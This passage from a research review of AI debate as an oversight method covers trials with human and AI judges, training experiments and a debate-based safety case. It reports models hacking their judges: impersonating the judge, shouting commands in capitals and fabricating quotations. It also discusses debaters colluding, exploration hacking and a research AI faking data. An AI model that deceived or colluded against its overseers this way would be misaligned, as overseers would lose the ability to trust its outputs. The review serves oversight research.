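More recent trials have begun to explain the mixed results. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critics were better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges treated the critics' statements as claims to check. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the judges mostly summarised the critics' statements and checked much less than they did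 without a critic.

Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, also reports gains for the same three pairings on maths. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effect of a good critic from that of generally more capable models.

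*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as judges in experiments with 507 participants in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

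Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real improvements, but guessing between two answers would score 50%. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues say shows that the benefit carried over, but that rise was well within what chance could produce.

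Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve and more right answers that a persuasive false argument could overturn. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When similar models deliberated, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it.

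### Judge hacking during training

A judge's mistakes matter more in training, because the model can learn to cause them. Judge hacking means earning high rewards by exploiting a judge's weaknesses instead of doing the task well.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training. It voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

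| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. More importantly, training with a critic kept the solver's accuracy near its peak, whereas without one, accuracy peaked and then fell while reward kept rising. Developers couldn't simply stop training at the peak on a task without an answer key, because they would have no way of knowing when accuracy had started to fall.

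Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate largely stopped the solver from hacking the judge, but the critic then started hacking it. The critic raised trivial objections to the wording of problems and wrote in bold capitals that the judge must reject the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique partly compensated for the weaker judge.

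In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment from the same year in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly misled the judge.

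Another test suggests that part of the difficulty is convincing the judge. The researchers froze the solver and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

### Optimising without training

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study debate. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, they imitated training by generating many responses and favouring those that the judge scored highly. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500.

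Best-of-*n* means drawing *n* responses at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If there are *N* responses and *r* is a response's rank, with *N* for the best, its chance of selection is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that nothing better gets drawn, and the second is the chance that everything drawn is worse. With 50 responses and ten draws, the best response has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a single draw. Selection works the same way for the critic, except that it favours the responses that give the solver the lowest score. Researchers can therefore vary the pressure on each player separately.

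Gould and colleagues used 28 questions on programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual logic puzzles. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, and they repeated the tests with two other judges and two other debaters. The results differed by task:

| Task | Optimising the solver against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a reply to the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Wins rose but accuracy fell | Reduced judge hacking | Raised accuracy further |
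| Formal proofs | Wins rose but accuracy fell | Reduced judge hacking | Lowered accuracy |
| Logic puzzles | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy rose | Raised accuracy further |

According to the report, just choosing the best of ten solutions raised accuracy by 20 to 40%. Debate also did better than letting the solver write out more reasoning on programming and logic puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on formal proofs.

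An ordinary critic following its prompt did about as well as an optimised one. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that critics not trained alongside the solver were no better than no critic, but the two results may be compatible. Choosing among ten responses exploits a critic's weaknesses much less than a long training run, during which the solver can learn what a fixed critic always misses. Gould and colleagues also say that their sample is too noisy to reveal small benefits from a better critic.

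The debaters couldn't reason privately, which put the critics at a disadvantage. A critic would often announce several flaws, realise they weren't flaws, and only then find a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

### The missing test of a single disputed step

In all these trials, the judge reads the whole solution or debate, so none tests the central idea of step-by-step debate, that the judge sees only the disputed step and the entries it depends on. The closest experiment is still Ought's 2020 study with film reviews, where people judged separate steps, but no model had been trained to mislead them.

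Showing the judge less might prevent some of the hacking. A critic couldn't invent a quotation if software retrieved the disputed entry, and it couldn't write in capitals if it could only name a line. A judge with a single question to answer would also find it harder to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' trial had a harder task because it had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and it might have had to solve the problem itself even after finding a faulty step. In a debate about a trace, finding a faulty step is enough to decide the outcome.

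Kenton and colleagues also tried having the solver write short, numbered steps, with no critic. Accuracy peaked lower than it did without this format and then fell faster, perhaps because the solver put effort into the format instead of the maths. This suggests that writing a trace could make a model worse at the task, although the experiment didn't test traces, since the solver chose the steps and the judge read all of them.

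Gould and colleagues plan to study protocols that encourage models to split problems into simpler claims. Developers could use mathematics problems with known answers to compare a judge who sees only a single disputed step with one who reads everything.

### Collusion and strategies that never appear

The prover and the challenger could also cooperate against the judge, for example if the challenger deliberately ignored some false steps. The rewards discourage this, because a challenger that ignores an error it could prove gives up a point. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that developers should start debate training before the models are misaligned enough to collude. They don't recommend relying on debate to catch models that developers already suspect, because such models could easily work together to fool the judge.

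Training can only reward moves that a model makes. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain moves so that training never reinforces them. If a challenger would point out a certain kind of error only once in a million debates, a training run of 100,000 debates has about a 10% chance of including even one such objection. If copies of one model play both roles, both may avoid the same subject without communicating, and their rewards would look normal.

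*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to obtain them reliably. The sketch suggests freezing the prover and training the challenger further. If the prover's reward then falls sharply, the challenger had been missing useful objections. It also suggests sampling many responses from a trusted model to estimate how much reward a search should be able to find. Other options are studying the model's internal workings, or building models that deliberately hold back and testing which methods expose them.

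Kenton and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers and, in one version with the weakened judge, told the critic to mislead the judge. Training overrode the solver's instructions, and the solver's accuracy peaked about as high as usual. But training didn't correct the critic, which kept inventing errors that the judge believed. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that this was a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a model has learned and is trying to protect.

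### A safety case for an AI researcher

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes a future AI system that does research inside an AI company. The paper focuses on the danger that the system sabotages the research, for instance by faking data.

The system works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question that would take people about one or two weeks, works for perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Another copy of the system advises the developers but can't run code, and it would need its own similar safety case.

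The sketch is written with prover-estimator debate in mind but is meant to suit other protocols too. The table shows how far debate about a full trace could support the sketch's four main claims.

| Claim | Support from step-by-step debate | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to play well | Proof that honest play is feasible | Evidence of convergence and exploration guarantees |
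| Models that play well give mostly correct answers | Proof that the debate reproduces the judge's procedure | Evidence that the procedure and human judgements are reliable |
| The error rate stays low in use | Further debates can provide feedback | Evidence that regular retraining works |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | None | Secure computers and an analysis of possible attacks |

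For the second claim, a full trace has two advantages over prover-estimator debate when answers are fixed. Hidden errors no longer defeat the challenger, and the argument doesn't have to be stable. But the claim also depends on human judgement, and the sketch uses a simulated judge in place of people. Developers would therefore need to show that people rarely make systematic mistakes and that the simulation copies them accurately. A capable simulation might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the model in training.

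An argument can also fail by using one term in different senses, even if each step looks correct. Someone judging a single step wouldn't notice. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent check between subclaims.

For the third claim, the developers would keep running debates on the system's answers and actions during use and retrain it regularly. They would check the finished paper more thoroughly and use it only if it passed all of several debates. This approach requires low stakes, meaning the system can't do much damage between an error and the next round of retraining.

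The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, fewer than one run in a million contains 30 or more. But a system that took 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others would also average 1%. An average rate is therefore weak protection against a system that chooses when to act badly. The sketch assumes that each bad action does as much harm as possible, but its calculation still needs good evidence about how bad actions cluster.

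The debate sketch concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for diverging from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases are often justifications written after development. The sketch partly avoids this criticism, since it involves choosing the setting before training and includes safeguards during use.

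### Does step-checking change debate's main assumptions?

One online commenter on Google DeepMind's 2024 summary of its safety work argued that doubly-efficient debate leaves the main problems of debate unsolved. The commenter worried most that a judge may never understand the concepts a much more capable model uses. People already struggle to understand one another's concepts, and the gap between a person and an advanced AI system could be far larger. The commenter also asked why anyone would hold a debate if an honest strategy were available, since they could ask the honest model instead.

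Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that debate theorems show that honest play wins under certain rules, so training under those rules would reward it. The theorems don't assume developers already have an honest model. He doubted that the gap between judge and debaters would grow so large that the judge couldn't understand them even with unlimited time and explanation, and he wanted developers to keep it small by using each generation of aligned systems to help supervise the next. Shah also considered everyday disagreements a poor guide to debate, because people usually try to make each other understand their whole position, while a debate can rest on a huge tree of arguments of which the judge sees only a small part.

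The commenter remained unconvinced and raised a practical problem with cross-examination. If training penalises a model for contradicting itself, someone has to decide how much each contradiction counts, especially when many arguments depend on the same point. This is less of a problem in the step-by-step protocol, because the judge rules on one step and a single false entry decides the debate.

Another participant proposed weakening a strong model by adding noise to its internal activity, which would give developers a series of judges separated by small steps in ability. The original commenter doubted this would work, because a small change in a model can cause a sudden jump in what it can do.

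The objection is right about the judge's understanding. Doubly-efficient debate removes the need for honest models with unlimited computing power, but it still requires a trace in which a person could judge every step. If a step uses an unfamiliar concept, the trace has to explain that concept in steps the person can follow, and the theorems assume that such an explanation exists. Shah's proposal to keep the gap small makes it more likely to exist for each new generation, but an error in supervising one generation could then affect the supervision of the next.
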